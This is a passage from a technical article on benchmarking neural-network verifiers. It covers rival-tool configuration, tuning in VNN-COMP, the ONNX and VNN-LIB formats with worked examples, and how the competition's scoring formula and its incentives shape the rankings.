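Switching off nnenum's search is harder to defend as equal treatment, because PEREGRiNN kept its own search, which samples random points from the allowed region and stops if one of them violates the property. Without its search, nnenum runs slightly faster on true properties, but on false ones it has to find the violation through its slower exact analysis. The effect on the final totals therefore depends on how many of the solved properties were false.

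Brix and colleagues report that nnenum finished fourth and PEREGRiNN sixth in the 2022 competition, where each team set up its own tool. The settings may have contributed to this reversal, but the different problems, the larger machines and two more years of development may have too.

The choice of version can also affect how well a competing tool performs. Duong and colleagues ran the versions of Marabou that its developers had entered in competition in 2021 and 2022, because the two performed differently. The 2021 version solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, while the 2022 version solved only 142. On the MNIST networks, the 2021 version solved 55 instances and the 2022 version solved 47. Testing only the 2022 version would have understated what Marabou could do.

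A comparison can also include improvements to the authors' own tool but not to its rivals. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, the 2024 paper on VeriStable, used scripts from the 2022 competition, although another competition had taken place in 2023. For α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, it gives the same counts as the earlier NeuralSAT paper on every benchmark both papers share. NeuralSAT, which comes from the same group as VeriStable, rose from 38 to 46 proofs on the residual networks. The rival tools may have improved similarly, but this comparison couldn't show it.

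Some authors copy a competing method's numbers from an older paper instead of running it. This is common in work on certified training. In the SABR example from the section on unknown results, half of SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP at 2/255 disappeared when the same verifier certified both networks.

Settings can also be wrong for the machine a tool runs on. NeuralSAT restarts its search after 50 seconds or 300 branches, so on a slow machine it may restart long before exploring 300 branches. Agate's developer reduced the batch size for benchmarks with large networks, presumably to fit the GPU's memory. On a card with more memory, the same batch size could leave much of the GPU idle.

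### Switching features off

Authors can reasonably argue for disabling parts of a rival verifier. Most verifiers combine an attack, a bounding method, a splitting rule and parallel search. If a paper proposes a new bounding method, a rival's better attack can hide the effect of the new bounds. Disabling the attack brings the comparison closer to one between bounding methods.

The objection is that the result no longer describes the tool that people use. VeriStable's experiments show how large the difference can be. VeriStable adds parallel search, restarts and stabilisation to NeuralSAT. Stabilisation looks for ReLUs whose sign follows from the splits already made, so that the tool needn't split them. The VeriStable paper tests combinations of these features on 51 hard MNIST instances.

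| Features switched on | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| None (NeuralSAT) | 4 |
| Stabilisation | 6 |
| Parallel search | 14 |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 |
| All three | 48 |

On the same instances, α,β-CROWN solved 40 and MN-BaB solved 20. Switching off restarts alone would therefore move VeriStable from first place to second. Switching off parallel search too would reduce it to six solved instances and put it behind MN-BaB.

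The table also weakens the argument that disabling other features isolates the effect of one idea. Stabilisation adds two instances on its own, but 24 when parallel search is already on. The paper explains that stabilisation narrows the search tree, which lets the parallel search cover more of it. A researcher who disabled parallel search to study stabilisation fairly would conclude that stabilisation hardly helps.

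Authors can test an idea without restricting rival tools by changing one part of their own. *PEREGRiNN* also does this. At each step, its verifier solves a simplified problem in which a ReLU's output may differ from its true value, and penalizes the differences. The paper replaces this penalty with three alternatives and leaves everything else unchanged. With time limits above about 1.2 seconds, the verifier proved more properties with the original penalty than with an unweighted penalty or none. This is better evidence for the penalty than the comparison with nnenum. For that comparison, the paper could have reported nnenum's results both with and without its search for counterexamples.

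### Tuning in the competition

VNN-COMP avoids much of the asymmetry by letting every team configure its own tool. Since 2021, teams have been free to choose different settings for each benchmark. To deter teams from tuning to particular instances, the organisers encouraged benchmark proposers in 2021 to supply a script that generates random instances, and made random instances mandatory in 2022. For the same reason, Kaulen and colleagues set the 2025 deadline for fixing parameters before the release of the final test sets.

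The teams use this freedom to different degrees. NNV's developers choose the solver approach for each benchmark, and PyRAT's developers can select different modes and kinds of bounds. Agate's developer changed only the batch size. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate copy of its tool for the competition and asks people to use the main version for everything except reproducing the competition results. The tool's first-place result therefore comes from a specially prepared version, and users of the main version may get different results.

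Drawing new instances prevents a team from tuning to particular images, but not to particular networks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, has only two networks, so a team can generate thousands of practice instances for them and choose the settings that work best. Those settings will probably also work well on the final instances, because the networks are the same. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that in 2022 teams could in practice tune for each network using its statistics.

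Whether the competition's use of expert-tuned settings is a flaw depends on the user. A company that will verify one network thousands of times can justify spending a week tuning settings, so the competition measures roughly what such a company could achieve with expert help. Someone who wants to check a single network once will probably use the defaults. König took the second perspective and ran all eight verifiers with default settings, though he considers both perspectives valid.

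Some of the verifiers do not return their counterexamples by default, so König counted an instance as proven when verdicts conflicted. This rule could reject a correct verdict from a tool that had found a real counterexample but did not return it under its default settings.

In their review of the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues write that many of the most successful tools are collections of different methods, each with its own settings. Performance can vary greatly with these settings, and people without detailed knowledge of a tool may struggle to choose them. They suggest restricting tuning for some or all benchmarks to encourage developers to write tools that configure themselves. Organizers could enforce this by generating random networks as well as random properties. Tools would then need a good general rule for choosing settings, because a list of settings for known networks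 would not cover the new ones.

According to Brix and colleagues, some tools are tuned so heavily for one year's benchmarks that running them on another year's doesn't meaningfully measure progress. If a new tool beats an old one on this year's problems, part of the gain may be because nobody tuned the old tool for them.

### The claim that NeuralSAT needs no tuning

Duong and colleagues, who developed NeuralSAT, say that it runs on the whole range of competition benchmarks without tuning. They contrast it with α,β-CROWN, whose developers tuned an average of ten parameters per benchmark, and suggest that NeuralSAT's performance on large networks may therefore generalise better.

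NeuralSAT uses one configuration for every benchmark, but its developers still chose the thresholds that trigger a restart and included a special method for problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. They could see the competition's benchmarks when they made these choices. A single configuration leaves much less room for tuning than ten parameters per benchmark, but the developers may still have fitted it to the collection as a whole.

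The competition partly tests whether a tool's default settings work on problems its developers had not seen. The NeuralSAT team did not change their tool between 2025 and 2026, so they could not have adapted it to anything new, and it still finished fourth of 13. Apart from its wrong answers, its defaults therefore work reasonably well on unfamiliar problems. A separate ranking for the new benchmarks would make the test stronger, because a tool that did well only on the old ones could still place high overall.

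Ladner and colleagues include Kaulen's explanation that he built SuperSimple partly because leading verifiers are so complex to configure. The tool shows what someone without specialist knowledge can achieve, and it finished ahead of four other tools. If SuperSimple solves an instance faster than a leading verifier, that verifier may have been poorly configured for that instance.

### Reusing competition scripts

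Authors can avoid choosing a rival's settings by reusing the scripts its developers wrote for the competition. The NeuralSAT and VeriStable papers both do this. It protects rivals from careless configuration and makes the experiment easier to repeat. It can even leave a rival better tuned than the authors' own tool. On the four competition benchmarks in the NeuralSAT paper, α,β-CROWN ran with settings its developers had tuned for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT had no such tuning.

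On those benchmarks, NeuralSAT proved 353 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 392. On CIFAR_GDVB, a new benchmark that α,β-CROWN's developers had never seen, NeuralSAT proved 58 and α,β-CROWN 60. α,β-CROWN's lead may have been smaller there because tuning had helped it on the old benchmarks, or because NeuralSAT's method is better suited to the new one, which contains only hard problems. Running α,β-CROWN with its default settings on all five benchmarks would help separate these explanations.

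Scripts from a rival tool's developers don't include settings for new benchmarks. When the VeriStable team ran α,β-CROWN on the team's new MNIST benchmark, the tool performed poorly with its default settings. It performed well after the team switched to the settings that α,β-CROWN's developers had written for mnistfc, an older benchmark with similar networks.

Reusing the mnistfc settings for α,β-CROWN was fair, and the paper reports it in a footnote. But some of the new networks are larger than any in mnistfc, so these settings may not suit them. VeriStable led on this benchmark by only eight instances, and α,β-CROWN's developers might have found settings that closed the gap. Authors could send a new benchmark to the developers of competing tools and ask for a configuration before the final comparison.

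Reusing scripts also requires being able to run the tool. Duong and colleagues left out VeriNet, which came second in 2021 and third in 2022, because they couldn't get a licence for the commercial solver it needs.

### How much tuning is worth

In automated configuration, a program searches for a tool's best settings, so the choice doesn't depend on the developer's judgement. The program tries many combinations of settings on training instances, keeps those that work best and then measures the result on different instances. Researchers can give every tool the same search time, so that no tool benefits from its developers' greater familiarity with it.

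König, Hoos and van Rijn (2022), in *Speeding up Neural Network Robustness Verification*, applied this approach to MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers that turn the problem into a mixed-integer program. They searched for a portfolio of good settings for the solver inside each verifier, without changing the verifiers' own methods. CPU time fell by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus.

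Gains of this size can exceed the differences that papers report between tools. *PEREGRiNN*, for example, reports that its verifier is 1.35 times as fast as Venus on average. The two studies used different problems, so the tenfold gain doesn't apply directly to that comparison, but better solver settings for Venus might have reversed such a small lead. PEREGRiNN also uses a commercial solver, so tuning might make it faster too.

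The main drawback of tuning each tool is the computing time. With 50 training instances and a five-minute limit, testing one configuration can take more than four hours, so testing 100 configurations of one tool on one machine could take over 17 days. Configuration programs reduce this time by abandoning poor settings early, but a fair search for five tools would still use much of the computing time available for most papers.

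For certified training, the closest equivalent is *CTBENCH*, by Mao and colleagues. *CTBENCH* retrained older methods with a fair training schedule and well-tuned settings, and certified all the networks in the same way. Almost every method did better than its published results, and the advantage that recent papers had claimed over older methods shrank considerably. The best method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was still more than eight points above that of IBP, so weak baselines explain only part of the apparent progress in that field.

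### Vibecheck and public benchmarks

Vibecheck, which finished second in 2026, shows how quickly developers can now build a tool that does well on known benchmarks. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak (one of the competition's organisers), call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they described what they wanted and let an AI system write the code. They say in the competition report that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, over two months. The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, an integer-programming solver and branch and bound on a GPU.

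Because the benchmarks are public, a coding system can continuously run the verifier on every published instance, see which ones time out, change the code and try again. It had plenty of instances to tune the verifier on, since 15 of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026 have names dating them to between 2022 and 2024. The code of many rival tools is also public. The competition's rules allow all of this, and human developers have long done the same more slowly.

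The result is strong evidence that two people with AI help can match years of work on problems of a known kind. It is weaker evidence that anyone could do so, because Bak had already spent years on nnenum, which, like Vibecheck, uses star sets. The result also does not show how well Vibecheck would do on unfamiliar networks. On Challenging Certified Training, which was new in 2026, Vibecheck finished 13.2 points behind α,β-CROWN, while on the other 23 benchmarks it was behind by an average of about 2.3 points. Such a gap would be expected from a tool fitted to older problems, but this is only one benchmark, and its selection of instances may have favoured α,β-CROWN.

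The organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck, which is reassuring for a program written by an AI system, but developing against public benchmarks makes this result less informative. Earlier competitions have published counterexamples for many instances, so developers can find and fix wrong "holds" answers on those before they submit. They can't catch a wrong answer this way if the property is false but no tool has found a counterexample.

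Bak's role as an organiser raises a separate question about access to the final instances. He is not unusual in this, since seven of the 13 tools in 2026 came from teams with a member who co-wrote the competition report. Nothing in the results suggests that any of them had an unfair advantage. The organisers could rule one out by drawing the random seed in public after all teams have submitted their tools.

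Keeping a few networks secret until the same deadline would show how much the leading tools depend on familiar benchmarks. These networks could come from the same families as the public ones, so that every tool can load them. If Vibecheck or α,β-CROWN did much worse on the secret networks than on the public ones, while NeuralSAT did about equally well on both, tuning would be the likely reason for the difference.

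## ONNX and VNN-LIB as common file formats

Since 2021, VNN-COMP has used ONNX files for networks and VNN-LIB files for properties. Without common formats, the organisers could not run 13 tools on networks that the tools' developers have never seen.

### Rewriting problems for each tool

Without common formats, someone comparing verifiers may have to prepare every problem separately for each tool. They rewrite the network's layers and weights, state the property in the tool's query language, and translate the answer back, including any counterexample. In a paper, the person doing this work is usually a developer of one of the tools being compared.

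Without a common format, the developer's own tool gets the network in the form it was built for, while the rivals get a translation. Even a correct translation can slow a tool down. For example, a 3×3 convolution, a small filter that slides over the image, has only nine weights on a grey image of 32×32 pixels. For a tool that reads only fully connected layers, the developer has to write it out as a 1,024×1,024 matrix with more than a million entries, nearly all zero. Mistakes are also more likely to survive in the rivals' versions, because developers who see their own tool fail on an easy problem will look for a bug, but they may accept a rival's failure as a valid result.

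Even with common file formats, benchmark networks are still sometimes rewritten to suit the tools. In TLL Verify Bench, a competition benchmark, the networks' natural form contains several parallel paths. Its proposer stacked these paths into a single fully connected network with many zero weights because many tools accept only that form, as Ladner and colleagues report. The rewritten network may still suit some tools better than others, but every tool gets the same one.

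### ONNX

An ONNX file describes a network as a graph. Each node is an operation, and each connection carries a tensor (an array of numbers) from one operation to the next. The file also stores the weights and the version of the operator set, which is the list of operations that ONNX defines. The two-pixel network from the first section needs four nodes:

1. MatMul multiplies the input [p, q] by a matrix, which gives [p − q, q − p].
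2. Relu replaces negative values with 0.
3. MatMul puts 0 in the first position and the sum of the two values in the second.
4. Add adds 0.3 to the first position.

The two output values are the scores for "plain" and "edge".

Researchers usually train a network in another program and then convert it to ONNX. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes this conversion as largely manual and unverified. A conversion error affects every tool equally, so the comparison is still fair. However, the proofs apply to the ONNX file and may not hold for the original network.

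### A property in VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 is a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard language for problems given to SMT solvers. This file describes robustness of the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, around the image in which both pixels are 0.5:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
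(assert (<= X_1 0.6))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the inputs p and q, and Y_0 and Y_1 are the scores for "plain" and "edge". The operator comes first, so (>= X_0 0.4) means X_0 ≥ 0.4. The file contains no reference to a network. The verifier receives the ONNX file separately and matches the X variables to the network's inputs and the Y variables to its outputs.

The last line is the opposite of what the user hopes to prove. The five assertions describe a counterexample, an allowed image for which "edge" scores at least as high as "plain". At this radius, "edge" scores at most 0.2 and "plain" always scores 0.3, so no image satisfies all the assertions. The answer is "unsat", and the property holds. If the limits are instead 0.3 and 0.7 (ε = 0.2), the image with X_0 = 0.7 and X_1 = 0.3 satisfies all the assertions because "edge" scores 0.4. The answer is then "sat", and the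 property is violated.

Users have to write this negation by hand, and it is easy to get wrong. For a classifier with ten classes, a counterexample is an image on which any of the nine wrong classes scores higher than the correct one, so the file must join nine comparisons with "or". Nine separate assertions would require all nine wrong classes to score higher on the same image, so a network that confuses only two classes would pass.

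One of the ACAS Xu properties requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The network recommends the action with the lowest output, so in a counterexample the output for "clear of conflict" must be no higher than any of the other four. This takes four separate assertions, and joining them with "or" would be a mistake because all four must hold.

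VNN-LIB 1.0 files get long because the format has no notation for a whole image. A CIFAR-10 property needs a declaration, a lower bound and an upper bound for each of 3,072 pixel values, which takes more than 9,000 lines if each declaration and bound is on its own line.

### What version 1.0 lacked

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes largely the same faults as Ladner and colleagues' paper. The two papers share four authors, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

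VNN-LIB 1.0 had no precise syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser as a result, and these accepted slightly different files.

Misreading a single symbol can change the correct verdict. In the SAT ReLU benchmark, a counterexample needs a main output of at least 1, and that output can never exceed 1. A parser that read ">=" as ">" would therefore turn all 50 false properties into true ones. Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities in 2026, but its developer doesn't say whether it rejected files containing them or misread them.

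Experts disagree about what VNN-LIB 1.0 included. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), who define its successor in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no official grammar to settle the question, so in practice the parsers determined what was allowed.

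Version 1.0 also assumed that each query involves a single network, run once. It therefore could not express queries that compare two networks, such as whether a compressed network always agrees with the original, or two runs of the same network, such as whether raising one input can ever lower the output.

### Putting the specification inside the network

Benchmark proposers worked around these limits by changing the network. LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its proposers had approximated the network with linear formulas and wanted to check that the output y stays close to them:

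Ax + b + u₁ ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u₂,

where x is the input and u₁ and u₂ set the margin. The allowed range for y therefore changes with x. The proposers added a connection that carries the inputs past the other layers to the output, followed by a linear layer that evaluates the formula. The VNN-LIB file then needs only conditions on the outputs. The added layers don't seem to have caused much difficulty, since nine of the 13 tools solved all 60 instances in 2026.

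The workaround had a larger effect on ml4acopf. Its networks predict how to run a power grid, and the properties limit how far a prediction may violate the physical constraints. Checking those constraints requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the proposers built the calculation into the ONNX file. The prediction network contains only linear layers and ReLUs, but a verifier must also handle the added trigonometric functions. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances, PyRAT 40 and NNV 19. A low score may therefore mean that a tool could handle the network but had trouble with the specification.

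Another benchmark, nn4sys, replaces the original network entirely. Some databases use several small networks to look up records, and the first one chooses which runs next. Verifiers had trouble with that selection step, so its proposers trained one larger network to do the same job. Proofs about the larger network don't carry over to the original system.

To compare two networks, or two runs of one network, proposers had to merge them into one file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier can't share bounds between merged copies of the same network. The merged file also differs from the files people run.

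### VNN-LIB 2.0

A VNN-LIB 2.0 file gives the version, declares the networks and then lists the assertions. After the version line, this example asks whether making pixel p brighter can lower the "edge" score of the two-pixel network:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output W float32 [1,2]))

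(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= V[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))

(assert (>= V[0,0] X[0,0]))
(assert (== V[0,1] X[0,1]))
(assert (< W[0,1] Y[0,1]))
```

Here g is a second use of the same network. Its input V has the same q as X and an equal or brighter p, and the last line requires V to have a lower "edge" score than X. The answer is "sat" because, with q at 0.5, raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.1.

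The "equal-to" line specifies that f and g use the same ONNX file. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect verifiers to become much faster by transferring bounds between such networks, but they give no measurements. A VNN-LIB file can also declare several inputs, such as an image and data about it, or refer to values inside the network.

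The new grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine, so ml4acopf would still need part of its calculation inside the network.

Each declaration gives the type of number and the shape of the array, so a type checker can reject a file that refers to the third pixel of a two-pixel image or compares a 16-bit number with a 32-bit one. Roy and colleagues also define mathematically when an input satisfies a file. They wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs, to check that its rules are consistent. They provide tool developers with a C++ parser and type checker that also works from Python and Julia. A shared parser should remove many of the old disagreements if teams use it, but some developers, such as Agate's, still write their own.

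### Adoption in 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and the newer version. Ladner and colleagues write that teams widely adopted the new version, but the main track is weak evidence of this because tools could use the 1.0 files when the new ones contained something they didn't support. SobolBox reads only version 1.0.

Four benchmarks in the competition's second track came only in version 2.0, with 50 instances each. Six of the 13 tools solved at least one of these instances:

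| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV | n2v | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 49 | 49 | 19 | 39 | 0 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 38 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 47 |
| Smart-turn multimodal | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero can also mean that the team did not enter the benchmark. Every solved instance in the last two rows was a counterexample, so these results don't show whether the tools can prove that a network is monotonic. The second row is better evidence that tools can reason about two networks at once, since α,β-CROWN proved 46 of those properties and PyRAT proved 40.

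### Unsupported operations

Common formats give every tool the same weights and the same property to verify, and they let outsiders rerun the comparison, but a tool may still be unable to process the network. ONNX defines many operations, and developers usually have to write separate code for each one they support. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that they do this even for functions as similar as ReLU and the absolute value.

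Only three tools solved any of the 45 instances in the traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks round many values to −1 or +1. α,β-CROWN solved 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. Competition rules count an unsupported network as unknown, so these scores don't distinguish an unsupported operation from a weak method. VNN-LIB 2.0 includes standard commands that a tool can use to report what it supports. The organisers plan to use these commands next year and could then list unsupported instances separately.

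### Input normalisation

Many image classifiers expect normalised pixels. Suppose a program subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25 before passing the image to the network. A radius of 2/255 in the original image is then 8/255 in the network's units. If the ONNX file omits the normalisation and the VNN-LIB file uses a radius of 2/255, every tool will test a quarter of the intended radius. Both files are valid, so parsing them will not reveal the error. Including the normalisation as the first layers of the ONNX file avoids the problem.

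Some network inputs can take only certain values, such as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A VNN-LIB file can require exactly one of those two values, but each choice of this kind makes verification harder. People writing specifications therefore usually allow everything from 0 to 1, and a verifier may return a counterexample at 0.97, which represents neither "yes" nor "no". Vehicle, a higher-level specification language than VNN-LIB, lets users describe how real-world values become network inputs and generates the low-level queries from that description.

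### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no way to specify whether a property concerned exact real numbers or the rounded arithmetic that computers use. In version 2.0, the type "float32" specifies 32-bit arithmetic. The type "real" allows a verifier to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and whoever writes the property accepts that the verdict may not hold when the network runs.

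Even "float32" leaves some results undefined, because ONNX does not fully specify its operations. ONNX's documentation describes convolution only as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". The program that runs the network may also merge layers or choose between several convolution algorithms, and these choices can change how results are rounded. Roy and colleagues therefore leave the meaning of the network to a separate definition for each ONNX version, but no such formal definition exists yet. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX but has not announced a release date.

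On the adaptive cruise control instances, α,β-CROWN answered "holds" on 34 of 50 and "violated" on 16, yet Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Tools therefore earned full points for opposite answers on at least one instance. Most likely, a counterexample passed the organisers' check only because the check allows a numerical tolerance.

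## How the VNN-COMP competition turns results into a ranking

VNN-COMP combines each tool's verdicts on thousands of instances into a single score. The scoring formula determines the penalty for a wrong answer, the weight of each benchmark and whether speed counts. The organisers have changed parts of the formula since 2021, and they publish enough detail for anyone to recalculate many of the rankings under other rules.

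### The current formula

Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct verdict of "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points and a wrong answer costs 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then compare each tool's points on a benchmark with those of the best tool there:

benchmark score = 100 × (10 × correct − 150 × wrong) / (most points of any tool).

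The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the final score is the sum over all benchmarks. Suppose the best tool has 400 points on a benchmark, and another tool has 150 points from 30 correct answers and one wrong one. The second tool's benchmark score is 37.5. Without the wrong answer, its benchmark score would have been 75.

The written rules don't mention negative totals, but the results tables show them as zeros. For example, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists NNV's score on the aircraft-parts benchmark as 0%, although its 23 correct and 27 wrong answers add up to −3,820 points.

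### Rule changes since 2021

| Year | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Wrong answer | Time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10, or 1 if a simple attack also succeeds | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second |
| 2023–2026 | 10 | 10 | −150 | none |

VNN-COMP last awarded a time bonus in 2022. The 2025 report says that the organisers awarded no time bonus "as opposed to previous years", but this doesn't mean that the bonus ended in 2025, because the same sentence appears in the 2023 report and in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024).

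The one-point rule of 2021 kept tools from earning full points for problems that need no verifier. On ACAS Xu, randgen, a random-testing program listed in the results but not among the twelve teams, found 28 counterexamples and scored 28 points. But the value of a counterexample depended on which simple attack the organisers had tried. Since 2022 every valid counterexample has earned 10 points, which helps tools that are good at attacks. In 2026, NNV earned 1,040 points for 104 counterexamples on the CORA benchmark. If a simple attack could have found them all, the 2021 rule would have given it 104 points, about half of what nnenum would have earned for its 21 proofs.

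The 2024 competition was the first with two scored tracks. Benchmarks outside the main track have their own ranking. Adding the 2026 scores from both tracks would leave the first six places unchanged and move n2v past Bright into seventh.

### Speed bonuses and start-up time

With the time bonus, a tool that was always fastest could earn 12 points per instance, so ten quick answers could earn more points than eleven slow ones. On CIFAR2020 in 2021, according to Bak and colleagues, OVAL solved 187 instances and scored 2,209 points, while α,β-CROWN solved 190 and scored 1,996. That benchmark did not count toward the ranking, but ACAS Xu did. On ACAS Xu, four tools each solved 185 instances but received benchmark scores from 90.7 (α,β-CROWN) to 100 (nnenum). Time bonuses made up 312 of nnenum's 1,910 points. Under the rules used since 2023, all four tools would have scored 100.

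A time bonus helps separate tools that solve everything, which the current formula cannot do. But when most answers take a few seconds, the result depends heavily on how the organisers treat overhead, the time a tool needs to start up. They measured it by running each tool on trivial networks and taking the shortest time. In 2021 it ranged from 0.2 seconds for Marabou to 52.2 seconds for RPM.

The organisers subtracted startup overhead from every running time. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* explains that loading a software library and acquiring a GPU can take about five seconds, much longer than verifying an easy instance. In practice, someone verifying many instances would usually start the tool once, while the competition restarts it for each instance.

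Since 2023 the correction has affected only the time limits, but it can still matter when they are short. The safeNLP benchmark, which tests two small text classifiers, allows 20 seconds per instance, and in 2026 the tool ACT needed 10.9 seconds to start. Without the correction, ACT would have had about nine seconds left to work on each instance.

### Third place in 2021

ERAN and OVAL shared third place in the 2021 competition because their order depended on the correction for start-up overhead. ERAN ran without a GPU on two benchmarks and with one on the others. It took 3.7 seconds to start without the GPU and 7.1 seconds with it. The original correction subtracted each tool's shortest start-up time in any mode from all of that tool's run times, so ERAN's corrected times for GPU runs were 3.4 seconds too long.

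Suppose ERAN needed half a second of real work on an instance, and a rival needed one second. ERAN's corrected time would be 3.9 seconds, and the rival would win the bonus. Subtracting the GPU overhead instead would give ERAN a time of half a second. Since the rules counted anything below one second as one second, the two tools would tie and both get two extra points.

Bak and colleagues published the ranking with both corrections:

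| Tool | One overhead per tool | Separate overhead per mode |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.2 | 779.7 |
| VeriNet | 701.2 | 705.0 |
| ERAN | 581.1 | 643.4 |
| OVAL | 582.0 | 581.8 |

ERAN gained 62.3 points from the change. On the benchmarks where it used a GPU, its bonuses for being fastest were worth about 60 points, so the time bonus explains nearly all of the gain.

With one overhead per tool, OVAL led by only 0.9 points, and the order could then also depend on how the organisers judged disagreements. Tools did not yet have to submit their counterexamples, so when one answered "holds" and another "violated", nobody could simply check which was right. The organisers considered two rules. Under majority voting, the verdict that most tools gave counts as correct. Under the odd-one-out rule, a tool counts as wrong only if it alone contradicts all the others, and the organisers ignore the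 instance if the split is less clear. If five tools answer "holds" and two answer "violated", the two tools lose 100 points each under majority voting, while no tool loses points under the odd-one-out rule. Under either rule, a tool can lose points for being the only one to find a real counterexample. The requirement to submit counterexamples, which began in 2022, removed the need for both rules.

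The near-tie between ERAN and OVAL in 2021 came mostly from the time bonus. On the eight scored benchmarks, ERAN solved 506 instances and OVAL solved 449, and the organisers counted no answers from either tool as wrong. Applying the 2026 formula to the 2021 verdicts gives ERAN about 670 points and OVAL about 594, whichever overhead correction is used. Much of that gap comes from the residual networks, where ERAN solved 43 instances and OVAL did not compete.

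### When a guess pays

A tool that runs out of time without finding a counterexample can answer "unknown" and get nothing, or it can guess "holds". Let p be the probability that the property is true. If the organisers detect every wrong answer, a guess earns 10 points with probability p and costs 150 with probability 1 − p. It pays on average when

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which means p > 150/160, or about 94%. With the penalty of 100 that applied in 2021 and 2022, the threshold was about 91%. An instant guess could also win the time bonus in those years, which lowered the threshold to 89%.

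But the organisers detect a wrong "holds" only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. If that happens with probability d, an undetected mistake earns 10 points like a correct answer, and the average gain from a guess is

10 − 160 × d × (1 − p).

Guessing "holds" therefore raises a tool's expected score when the chance of being caught, d × (1 − p), is below 1/16. If rivals expose half of the false properties, the minimum p falls from 94% to 87.5%. If they expose one in ten, it falls to 37.5%, so a tool could gain by answering "holds" on some properties that are more likely false than true. The 2026 rule that near-miss counterexamples cannot refute a "holds" answer lowers d a little further.

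SobolBox, which bases its "holds" answers on sampling, shows that such answers can gain points in practice. In the 2025 results with the exact check, from Kaulen and colleagues, it had 1,122 credited "holds" answers and 55 wrong answers. If all 55 were refuted "holds" answers, the organisers caught 4.7% of its "holds" answers, which is below the break-even rate of 6.25%. With the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the share caught rises to 37%, but SobolBox still kept most of its total score because of the floor at zero.

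That floor makes guessing more attractive for a tool that would otherwise score nothing on a benchmark. If the tool answers "holds" on all 100 instances of a benchmark and other tools refute k of those answers, its score before the floor is 1,000 − 160k points. This is positive if k is six or less, and the floor raises it to zero if k is larger.

A higher penalty for wrong answers would do little to discourage guessing. If a property has an 80% chance of being true and rival tools expose one false property in ten, the penalty would have to reach 490 points before guessing that the property holds stopped raising a tool's expected score. The floor on scores would still protect tools with no points to lose. Benchmarks with known answers directly increase the share of false properties that are exposed.

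### The ViT benchmark in 2023

Undetected mistakes can also change a ranking when nobody has guessed an answer. In 2023, a bug made Marabou's 200 "holds" answers on the ViT benchmark unreliable, but no other tool refuted them, so Marabou scored 100 on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN, with 79 proofs, scored 39.5.

Adding up the ten benchmark scores in the 2023 report gives these totals for the leading tools:

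| Tool | As scored | Without Marabou's ViT answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 991.4 |
| Marabou | 594.0 | 494.0 |
| PyRAT | 585.4 | 585.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 547.0 |

Marabou finished second, 8.6 points ahead of PyRAT. It would have finished fourth if the organisers had discarded its ViT answers. Discarding them may be too harsh, since α,β-CROWN proved that 79 of the 200 properties are true. But if 79 remained the highest count, Marabou without the bug would have needed at least 73 correct proofs on this benchmark to stay ahead of PyRAT, and nobody knows whether it could have found them.

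### What one wrong answer costs

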